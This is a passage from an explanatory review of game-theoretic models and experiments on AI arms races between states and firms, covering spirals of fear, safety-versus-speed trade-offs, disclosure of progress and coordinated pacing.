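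This comparison both makes committed racers rarer and gives half the types a cost above 10, so those types would never race. (Baliga and Sjöström rule out such types by assumption.) A cleaner test changes only the spread, keeping the 10 per cent of committed racers but giving all the other types costs between 5 and 9. The 10 per cent risk makes racing worthwhile for costs of up to 1.81, but no type has a cost between 0.9 and 5, so the spiral never starts and only 10 per cent race.

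Committed racers start the spiral, but it spreads only through states that are almost committed racers. It continues only if each step adds enough types just above the last ones to frighten the next group. This also explains why Schelling found no multiplier effect. In his model, both sides had the same known preferences and some chance of attacking irrationally, so there were no types between the peaceful and the dangerous.

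In the version with a gap, a race is no longer inevitable, but both states racing is still a second equilibrium. If each state came to think that the other was more than about 79 per cent likely to race, all the conditional cooperators would race too.

The size of *d* matters just as much as the spread of costs. This table returns to costs spread evenly from 0 to 9 and gives the share of types that race once the spiral has stopped:

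| Loss from holding back alone (d) | If 10% are committed racers | If 1% are committed racers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 47% | 8% |
| 6 | 23% | 3% |
| 4 | 15% | 2% |

This supports Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma. When the loss from falling behind is 10, the share that races is the same whether committed racers are common or rare. When the loss is 8, making them rare cuts that share from 47 to 8 per cent. Evidence that a rival is probably not a committed racer therefore does most to prevent a race when falling behind would be survivable. Partial reassurance is least useful to those who have the most to fear from a race because they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

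### What a state infers from a rival's arming

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state must choose before it can see what the other does. The states in Andrew Kydd's "Game Theory and the Spiral Model" (1997) first decide whether to arm and then whether to attack, and each can draw conclusions from the other's arming. In Baliga and Sjöström's summary, some of Kydd's states are greedy and want war, while others are security seekers and want peace.

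Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is greedy. A greedy state would certainly build new weapons, and a security seeker would build them half the time, out of fear. If the rival builds, the state should raise its estimate that the rival is greedy to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), or 46 per cent. The state has good reason to be more afraid, even though its rival may be a security seeker. Kydd shows that escalation provokes fear this way even between governments with no bias against each other.

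How much a state can learn from whether its rival arms depends on how frightened peaceful states already are. If peaceful states armed only a tenth of the time, seeing the rival arm would raise the estimated chance that it is greedy from 30 to 81 per cent, but if they always armed, the estimate would stay at 30. Arming is most alarming when the two sides are fairly relaxed, because a peaceful state would then have had little reason to arm. Not arming can then be reassuring too, if a greedy state would be unwilling to go without weapons.

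Kydd's spiral calls for a different remedy from a spiral caused by misunderstanding. Notes for a course on the causes of war at MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) use the name "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and call those caused by security competition "security dilemma" conflicts. Pointing out the misperception may calm a conflict of the first kind. But the state in the example has made no such mistake, since 46 per cent is the right estimate given what it has seen. It needs new evidence, which only the rival can supply.

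Kydd's account leaves out the spread of fear from one type of state to another and repeated rounds of arming, both of which an AI race might include. Baliga and Sjöström point out that fear cannot spread this way when there are only a few distinct types, and that security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Fearon notes that Kydd's models allow only one round of arming, so they are poorly suited to studying how a race develops or whether it settles down.

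### When both sides are unsure of the same danger

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state cannot infer anything about its rival's aversion to racing from its own. They justify this by noting that national prestige, domestic politics and leaders' other priorities differ between countries. But the danger of losing control of a hurried AI system depends partly on the technology, so it is partly the same for every state. A government whose scientists judge the danger to be high therefore has reason to think that its rival's scientists do too.

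Economists call a game with this kind of shared uncertainty a *global game*, an idea from "Global Games and Equilibrium Selection" (1993) by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Baliga and Sjöström explain that each player sees the true payoffs with a small error, and that these errors can leave one equilibrium where exact knowledge would have left two. The remaining equilibrium is the *risk-dominant* one. When the players are in the same position, this is the equilibrium in which each makes the choice that would be best if the other were equally likely to choose either option. It looks safer than the other equilibrium but may be worse for both players.

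With *d* at 10 and *m* at 0.9, a state that sees an even chance of its rival racing does better to race if the cost of racing is below 5.45. Suppose both states face the same cost, but each estimates it slightly inaccurately. A state that puts the cost at 0.8 will race whatever its rival does. One that puts it just above 0.9 would like to hold back, but its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees about an even chance that the rival will race, and races too. The same reasoning then applies to a state with a slightly higher estimate, and so on up to 5.45.

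A second chain of reasoning runs downward from high estimates. A government that puts the cost above 10 will hold back whatever its rival does. A government with an estimate just below 10 sees about an even chance that its rival's estimate is above 10, so it holds back too. The same reasoning then applies to lower and lower estimates, down to 5.45. It works only if both sides think a cost above 10 is possible, however unlikely. The two chains meet at 5.45, so every other estimate leads to a definite choice.

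Two governments that put the cost at about 5 will therefore race, although both would rather hold back together and each is nearly sure of what the other thinks. If both put it at about 6, they will hold back. So unlike the spiral, this kind of doubt favours restraint when the states' trust thresholds are below 50 per cent. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states' thresholds reach 50 per cent when losing control would be about 2.9 times as bad as winning safely is good. New evidence of danger that both governments can see may therefore end a race even if it changes their estimates only slightly, provided that it moves them across the line between racing and holding back.

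### When interests really are opposed

Better information can prevent a race only if both sides would hold back once they had it. In the example with costs from 0 to 9, if both costs became public, mutual restraint would be possible whenever neither state was a committed racer, which is true of 81 per cent of pairs. Baliga and Sjöström show that fear cannot spread if one state's preferences are common knowledge, so revealing only one state's cost would still allow restraint in most pairs. If that cost were at least 1.81, the state could hold back despite the 10 per cent risk that its rival was a committed racer, and any conditional cooperator on the other side could safely do the same. Both would then hold back in about 72 per cent of pairs.

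These figures depend on states being only slightly tempted to race when their rivals hold back. If *m* were 4.5, half of all types would be committed racers, and complete information would allow restraint in only 25 per cent of pairs. If it were 8.1, that share would fall to 1 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if moving first brings a large advantage, the real game is more likely to be a Prisoner's Dilemma and the problem becomes one of deterrence. They assume in their model that distrust causes arms races, so the model cannot be used to show that distrust caused any particular race.

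Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* instead describes races that come from a real conflict of interest combined with doubt about whether at least one side can sustain higher military spending. Each government already knows that its rival's aims are hostile but is unsure how long the rival can keep up, so it might keep spending in the hope that the rival will give up. Kydd finds that this supports the common criticism that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

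But information may still be useful when interests conflict. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), a review of formal models, discusses the Coase theorem, under which rational parties who can negotiate freely will reach the outcome with the greatest total gain. A war is generally not that outcome, and neither is a race that wastes money and risks a disaster. The theorem requires complete information and no limits on what one side can pay the other. Two committed racers who knew each other's preferences might therefore find a deal, perhaps one that gave the more reluctant state a larger share of the benefits of AI. They would also need a way to enforce it, since each would still gain by racing while the other kept its word.

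A government can do serious damage by misjudging whether a rival is aggressive or insecure. Jervis warns that leaders alert to the security dilemma may treat an aggressor as merely insecure, as Britain did with Hitler. The opposite mistake is to treat an insecure rival as an aggressor, and so start the race that both wanted to avoid.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over the values of *m* and *c*. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, more capability always means more security, so every state is a committed racer and doubt about a rival doesn't affect whether it races. Katzke and Futerman think a racing state is likely to destroy itself, which would mean that *c* is high and few states are committed racers. The spiral is therefore a worry mainly for people who already believe racing is dangerous. It explains how governments that share this belief could race anyway.

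### How much depends on the assumed distribution

The model's result depends on how governments' private costs of racing to AGI are distributed, which nobody has measured. The multiplier condition always holds if low costs are at least as common as high ones, and it fails if low costs are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström analyze both cases and do not claim to know which is realistic.

The spiral also requires states to be very unsure how strongly a rival would dislike a race if it is not a committed racer. Suppose that *d* is 10 and *m* is 0.9 as before, but that each state is 95 per cent sure that the other's cost is between 4 and 5. Even if every type outside that range raced, the risk of facing a racer would be only 5 per cent. A state with a cost in that range would then lose 0.5 on average by holding back and at least 3.1 by racing, so it could safely hold back despite some doubt about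 whether its rival is a committed racer. Governments that have studied each other for decades may know how strongly their rivals would dislike a conventional arms race. They are less likely to know this about a race to AGI, since many have yet to settle their own view of the danger.

Shared uncertainty does not remove the problem. Baliga and Sjöström report that, according to later work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, there is a single equilibrium if the states' preferences are unrelated and uncertain enough, or if they are closely enough related. Otherwise there is more than one equilibrium, and the mathematics does not determine which one the states will reach.

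Another assumption is that a state becomes more willing to race when it expects its rival to race. Using a different model, Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that this holds when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's aggression discourages the other's. Fear of a racing rival might make states back down, as in the game of Chicken, if they thought two hurried AI programmes would be far worse than one. A spiral could not escalate far among such states, though the boldest could exploit the others.

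The full spiral also requires governments to follow a long chain of reasoning about each other. Schelling remarked that a chain of "he thinks I think" can be no longer than a player has the time or stamina to follow. If governments stopped after two steps of the example, 30 per cent of types would race instead of all of them. They might still reach the full race by experience, as each round of building frightened a few more states, but that would take years, and something else could interrupt it in that time.

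Finally, each state in the model chooses only once, whereas governments developing AI choose again with every budget and every new data centre. A state that would fall behind only gradually could hold back for a few months without losing much ground, and use that time to find out whether its rival was racing.

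## How hidden progress and uncertain danger change the choice

A state that doubts its rival's intentions usually also has to guess how far the rival's programme has got and how dangerous the technology is. The American atomic bomb project faced both problems. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until the first test (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023). The government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

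In formal models, letting each side see the other's progress can make a race more dangerous, because a state that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Einstein's remark suggests that seeing each other's progress would make races safer.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

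A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters, relative to cutting safety, in deciding who wins. When µ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled one by cutting safety.

Suppose two teams have *e* at 1 and µ at 2, and neither knows any capability, even its own, perhaps because nobody yet knows what building the AI will require. If a team cuts its safety by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now a point higher. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster.

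If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A strong team expects to win, so it can be careful, but a weak one can win only by taking fewer precautions. The average risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were any more careful, the other team could drop all its precautions and win. The average risk rises to 42 per cent, but the effect of openness on any particular pair depends mostly on the gap between them:

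| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more the teams know, the greater the danger. Their formulas do not always support this, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper. Here are the average risks for two teams at other values of *e* and µ:

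| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest in every row when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but a government can hardly avoid knowing what its own laboratories can do. Its practical choice is between secrecy and openness, and openness is safer in the last row. Lower enmity reduces the risk in almost every case, whatever the teams know.

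Armstrong and colleagues' model probably overstates how reckless states would be, because in it a disaster is never worse than a victory by the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. The teams in Armstrong's model also cannot agree to stop, and they cannot change their minds after seeing what a rival does.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, so when two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. The chance that a state wins depends on its lead in score multiplied by *m*, which they call the decisiveness of the race:

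chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public capabilities make the race safer than private ones when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher.

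The switch occurs because the danger comes from different states under openness and secrecy. When capabilities are public, most of it comes from rivals that discover they are almost level. As luck becomes more important, these rivals gain much less by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that assume they are behind. These states become careful more slowly as luck grows in importance, and openness would show some of them that they had no need to hurry or no realistic chance of winning.

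Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is best early in research or in a new field, when effort has unpredictable results, and that secrecy is safer when the goal is close. They support this with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain the spending equally well.

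Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the 1950s missile race shows why disclosure has to be credible. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the lack of disclosure can explain only part of the race, because the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

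The advice depends on how close governments think human-level AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could make states less careful, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. If governments now think it is only a few years away, the same model implies that publishing their exact positions in the race has become more dangerous.

The race is also more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster, as is likely when several countries test advanced AI. Each state then gives up just as much by being cautious but controls only part of the risk. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose a safety level 55 per cent as high as they would if only the winner's system could cause a disaster. The exception is when states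 would have had more than enough reason to take full precautions in the winner-only case.

### Laggards, leaders and safer technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind, although Emery-Xu and colleagues' result might suggest that two states with public capabilities are always in most danger when they are level. In their model, two states can see each other's technical knowledge, which grows over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, and the risk from any given version falls as the state learns more. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, winning 0 and losing −e.

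In a simplified example, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing, in which case it loses. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, then deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6*e* and waiting is worth −*e*, so the laggard deploys if *e* is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 2 per cent and the chance of disaster stayed the same, it would deploy only if *e* were above about 0.83.

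The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that hates to lose and is close enough to have a chance of winning. Catching up would make it less dangerous, because it could then deploy an equally powerful AI system with less risk and would have better prospects if it waited. A laggard that is too weak to win, or that does not much mind losing, stays out of the race while it is behind and becomes a danger only when it catches up.

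Safety research can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything unless the state that is behind catches up, and even then they choose a weaker version. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely. Further improvements would reduce the danger again, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful version.

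This makes errors about the danger especially harmful. If a government wrongly believed that the risk had fallen from 21 to 16 per cent, it would deploy as readily as if the fall were real, but each deployment would be as dangerous as before.

In the model, each state always knows how far the other has got, so the model cannot show whether states should reveal their progress. It does cover the spread of know-how, which people also call openness. A leak can reduce the danger if it brings a bitter but capable laggard level with the leader, but it can increase the danger if it makes a hopeless laggard capable. A leader can also share know-how as part of a bargain, as in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, where a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other discoveries in return.

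### Pacing the frontier

In most of these models, each state decides how careful to be before it can see its rival's choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models a race in which each side can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment in response to the other. The players are two profit-maximising firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

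Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. The *capability frontier* is the capability of the more advanced firm. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed and outside their control.

A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, but then it can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, and it may increase with how far the frontier is above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold reaches their level.

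A firm's profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's, with α greater than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but with no risk of disaster.

#### When both firms prefer pacing

Suppose that the hazard is constant above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, with current profits set at 1 and future profits discounted at a rate *r*, each firm's expected profits are worth

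- 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) if both pace;
- 1 ÷ (r + hazard − (α − β)) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, profits grow at 4 per cent a year in a race and 2 per cent when both firms pace. The hazard must therefore reach 0.02, or about a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, before pacing is worth as much as racing. The discount rate does not affect this threshold, though it would if the hazard increased during the race.

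#### What the firms will do

This comparison shows which outcome the firms prefer, but they could prefer pacing and still race. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem identifies when each pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium. If the hazard varies, they use an *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same amount. With α at 0.10, β at 0.06 and *g* at 0.5, the three regions are:

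| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.02 | Only racing |
| From 0.02 to (1 − g)α, or 0.05 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.05 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff equals the one in the payoff comparison, but it comes from a separate argument about what a firm can achieve alone. By racing, a firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff of a mutual race, whatever its rival does, so it will not pace forever if a mutual race is worth more than pacing. If pacing is worth more, each firm can keep to it, knowing that breaking away would make its rival race to catch up.

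The upper cutoff comes from the case where the rival always races. A firm level with this rival gains no safety by slowing down, since the rival's system sets the frontier. But a firm slightly ahead can keep the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. This gives both firms a period without danger but costs the leader (1 − g)α in profit growth, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than (1 − g)α. Slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together because the rival's progress continues to reduce the firm's profits.

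In the middle region, the firms have the same problem as two states in a Stag Hunt. Fudenberg and Koh also study a wider class of profits. They show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, a simple threat can sustain pacing exactly when both firms prefer it to a mutual race. Under this threat, each firm paces until the other breaks away, then races forever.

This depends on being able to respond. Suppose that the hazard is 0.03 and *r* is 0.08, but that each firm must choose once and for all between pacing and racing. Its expected profits are then:

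| Only the firm races | Both pace | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 8.3 |

These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both firms race. When the firms can watch and respond to each other, neither can expect to race alone for long enough to get the payoff of 25.

The firms can also start pacing too late. If they are level but already above the threshold, they must pause and bear the risk until safety catches up. With the same numbers, pausing is worthwhile only if safety would catch up within about 3.4 years. If it would take longer, both firms prefer to keep racing, even though they would have preferred pacing if they had started at the threshold.

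Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 0.02 to 0.01 and from 0.05 to 0.025. A hazard of 0.03 would then rule out the racing equilibrium. The gain is smaller when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold. In that case, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

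#### Doubt about the danger itself

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard of racing, but nobody knows it for AI. Suppose racing is equally likely to be harmless or to have a constant hazard of 0.05. The average hazard is then 0.025, and the firms would prefer pacing if they knew the hazard was above 0.02. But a mutual race is worth 25 if it is harmless and 11.1 if it is not, or about 18.1 on average. Pacing is worth only 16.7, so both firms would choose to race.

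Doubt about the danger makes racing more attractive to firms here, because a firm can lose only its future profits in a disaster, whereas a harmless race would let those profits grow for decades. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society. A government would have to count much of that harm, so the same doubt would not necessarily push it towards racing.

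### Progress hidden until deployment

AI companies' internal systems are often more advanced than the ones they have released. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new system stays secret for a fixed time and produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A firm can then race in secret while its rival paces. When the rival finds out, it can start racing too, but the lead is already permanent.

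A longer delay makes cheating more profitable. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the delay. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible however long the delay. In between, as long as the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing is possible only up to a maximum delay. With α at 0.10, β at 0.06, *g* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.08, a constant hazard gives these limits:

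| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.021 | 0.6 years |
| 0.025 | 2.9 years |
| 0.03 | 6.3 years |
| 0.04 | 16.2 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any |

Firms that only slightly prefer pacing to racing need almost immediate disclosure, while those that fear a race more can tolerate a longer delay because they have more to lose by starting one. This pattern matters more than the number of years, because the assumed growth rates are modest. If profits, discounting and danger all changed ten times as fast, the limit of 6.3 years (now for a hazard of 0.3 per year) would be about seven and a half months.

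Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator follow their research. This would not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh support openness, while Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can be dangerous, because rivals in the two models can use information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rival is and can respond only by taking more or less risk in a race that will happen anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether their rival is keeping to the pace and can punish it if it isn't. Publishing exact capabilities is therefore most dangerous when two states are almost level, a small lead would be decisive and neither can make its restraint depend on the other's.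 If both can make their restraint conditional, each needs to know promptly whether the other has sped up, and they may be able to show this without revealing technical details that would help a rival overtake.

The assumption that hidden systems are harmless is doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. If secret systems are dangerous, a firm keeping to the safe pace could suffer a disaster before it sees any sign that its rival is cheating.

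Applying the model to states changes the balance between α and β, because a government that cares mainly about relative power loses almost as much from its rival's progress (β) as it gains from its own (α). If β were 0.09 instead of 0.06, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.02 to 0.005, but the upper one would stay at 0.05. Two such governments would prefer pacing to racing even if the danger were slight, but the range of hazards at which they could end up racing anyway would be wider.

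The model also has no point at which one firm wins for good. A firm that falls behind earns less, but it can always start racing, and that threat deters its rival from racing first. If a secret programme could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone discovered it, the rival could not respond in time, so its threat would no longer deter. Governments that expect such an advantage would need to detect a secret race before it reached that point, even if both preferred pacing.

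## Evidence from experiments and past arms races

Researchers can't rerun the race to AGI to see what changes the result, so the evidence on whether people and governments behave as the models assume comes from experiments with small sums of money, role-play exercises and earlier arms races. The experiments give good support to the assumption that people who don't want to attack will do so out of fear, but much less to the idea that people hold back once the danger is great enough.

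### Attacking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether people attack when neither side has anything to gain by it. In the original game, as described in a follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and see a button on a screen. If neither presses it for a minute, both keep all their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, costs the other 1,000 yen and disables the other's button.

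Both players do best by waiting, so a player presses the button either out of spite or for fear that the other will. To separate the two motives, the researchers gave some players a working button and an opponent without one. Only 1 of these 26 players pressed it, compared with almost half when both players had a button. With such a small sample, the true share of spiteful players could be several times higher than 1 in 26, but fear must explain most of the difference.

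Even a fairly small chance of being attacked makes pressing worthwhile. Suppose that when both players press, each is equally likely to be first. Against an opponent who presses, pressing is worth 950 yen on average and waiting is worth 500. Against an opponent who waits, pressing costs 100 yen. Pressing is therefore the better choice if the chance that the opponent will press is above 18 per cent. Almost half of players pressed, so those who attacked out of fear had judged their opponents correctly, even though hardly anyone would have attacked without that fear. This resembles the spiral, in which a few committed racers frighten many others, but the players may have overestimated each other's spite without any long chain of reasoning.

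The 2017 study repeated the game with 176 Japanese students, who started with 1,000 yen and lost only 500 if the other player pressed first. Of these students, 19 per cent pressed. With less to lose, a player should press only if the chance of an attack is above 33 per cent, so those who pressed were making a mistake, as they could expect about 861 yen on average, against 904 for waiting. The fall in attacks fits the theory, since the fear of being attacked first should matter less when the loss is smaller. But the two studies used different participants and time limits, which could also explain some of the change.

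Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, let the threat continue over many rounds. In each round a player could wipe out the other's earnings, cut their future income and remove their ability to strike back. They too found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. Up to 80 per cent of players struck, according to a later paper by Abbink, although nobody could make money by striking. Some pairs built enough trust to avoid hostilities despite the continuing threat.

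### Adding an arms race

In the later paper, *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) made players buy the means to attack. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could spend 1 dollar on a "rocket". Striking cost 1.50 dollars. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all past earnings from these rounds and 90 per cent of future ones. If the two had equally many, both suffered these losses, and if the attacker had fewer, only the attacker did. Two players who cared only about money would never buy a rocket or strike.

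The experiment compared this basic game with three variations. When players could not see how many rockets the other had, they struck much less often, though they did not buy significantly fewer rockets. When one player began half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be level, strikes were far more common. When players earned their money by bargaining with each other, and a strike would end the bargaining, there were fewer strikes.

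The first result bears on whether states should reveal their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps because each side can punish the other for speeding up. In the experiment, openness let the stronger player see when an attack was safe, whereas hidden stocks made every attack a gamble because the victim might be better armed. The danger of openness therefore depends on whether a state that knows it leads can do something decisive, which might include sabotaging its rival's data centres but not just building its own next system faster.

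A lead can also be dangerous if it is about to disappear. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied bargaining between a rising power and a declining one. The declining power could fight now or face a stronger opponent later, and it fought less often when the coming shift in power was smaller. Communication and repeated dealings between the players also made war less likely.

### Talking before choosing

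Communication can help players cooperate even more when their interests are closer. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) is the standard demonstration. In its Stag Hunt experiment, a player who chose the safe option received 800 points whatever the other player did. A player who chose the cooperative option received 1,000 points if the other did too and nothing otherwise. The trust threshold is therefore 80 per cent.

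Without communication, both players in almost every pair ended up choosing the safe option. When one player could first send a non-binding message announcing a choice, about half the pairs cooperated. When both could, about nine in ten did. One-way messages may have worked less well because the sender could not tell whether the receiver believed them.

This is encouraging for two governments that both want restraint, but the payoffs made the messages easy to believe. A player who planned to take the safe 800 points gained nothing by persuading the other to cooperate, and so had no reason to lie. But a state that plans to race usually does better if its rival holds back, so its promise of restraint is less credible than a player's promise in this experiment.

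### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, comes closer to the choice AI developers face. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The participants' average age was 28, and about 44 per cent were from South Africa.

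Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, could then lose everything. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

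Mutual unsafe play, worth 68 units before the risk, falls below the 59 from mutual safe play once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent. The risk also changes which game the players are in. If each player had to choose one option for the whole race, the payoffs would be as follows, with the trust thresholds calculated from them:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only the player unsafe | Both unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Game | Unsafe choices actually made |
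|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt, threshold 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt, threshold 3% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely players acted between a maximum risk of 60 per cent and one of 90 per cent. The higher risk should make it far easier to hold back, and they had preregistered their prediction that players would be safer under it.

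Part of the explanation is that players could switch between safe and unsafe choices from round to round. In a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize and adds only a 10 per cent risk of losing it, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. The player's expected payoff is then about 99 units instead of 59. A little unsafe play could therefore be tempting at any level of maximum risk, provided the rival did not copy it in time. A real developer might be in a similar position if each shortcut added little danger and a tiny lead decided the race.

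Players acted unsafely more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first results did not match their model, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group whose maximum risk was 60 per cent. The size of the risk had no significant effect in the regressions, which adjusted for nationality and other differences between participants.

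#### What players responded to

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The researchers had also preregistered a prediction that risk-taking in this choice would be related to unsafe play in the race, but they found no relationship.

The findings about rivals and race position came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their registered predictions had failed. They need a new test, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

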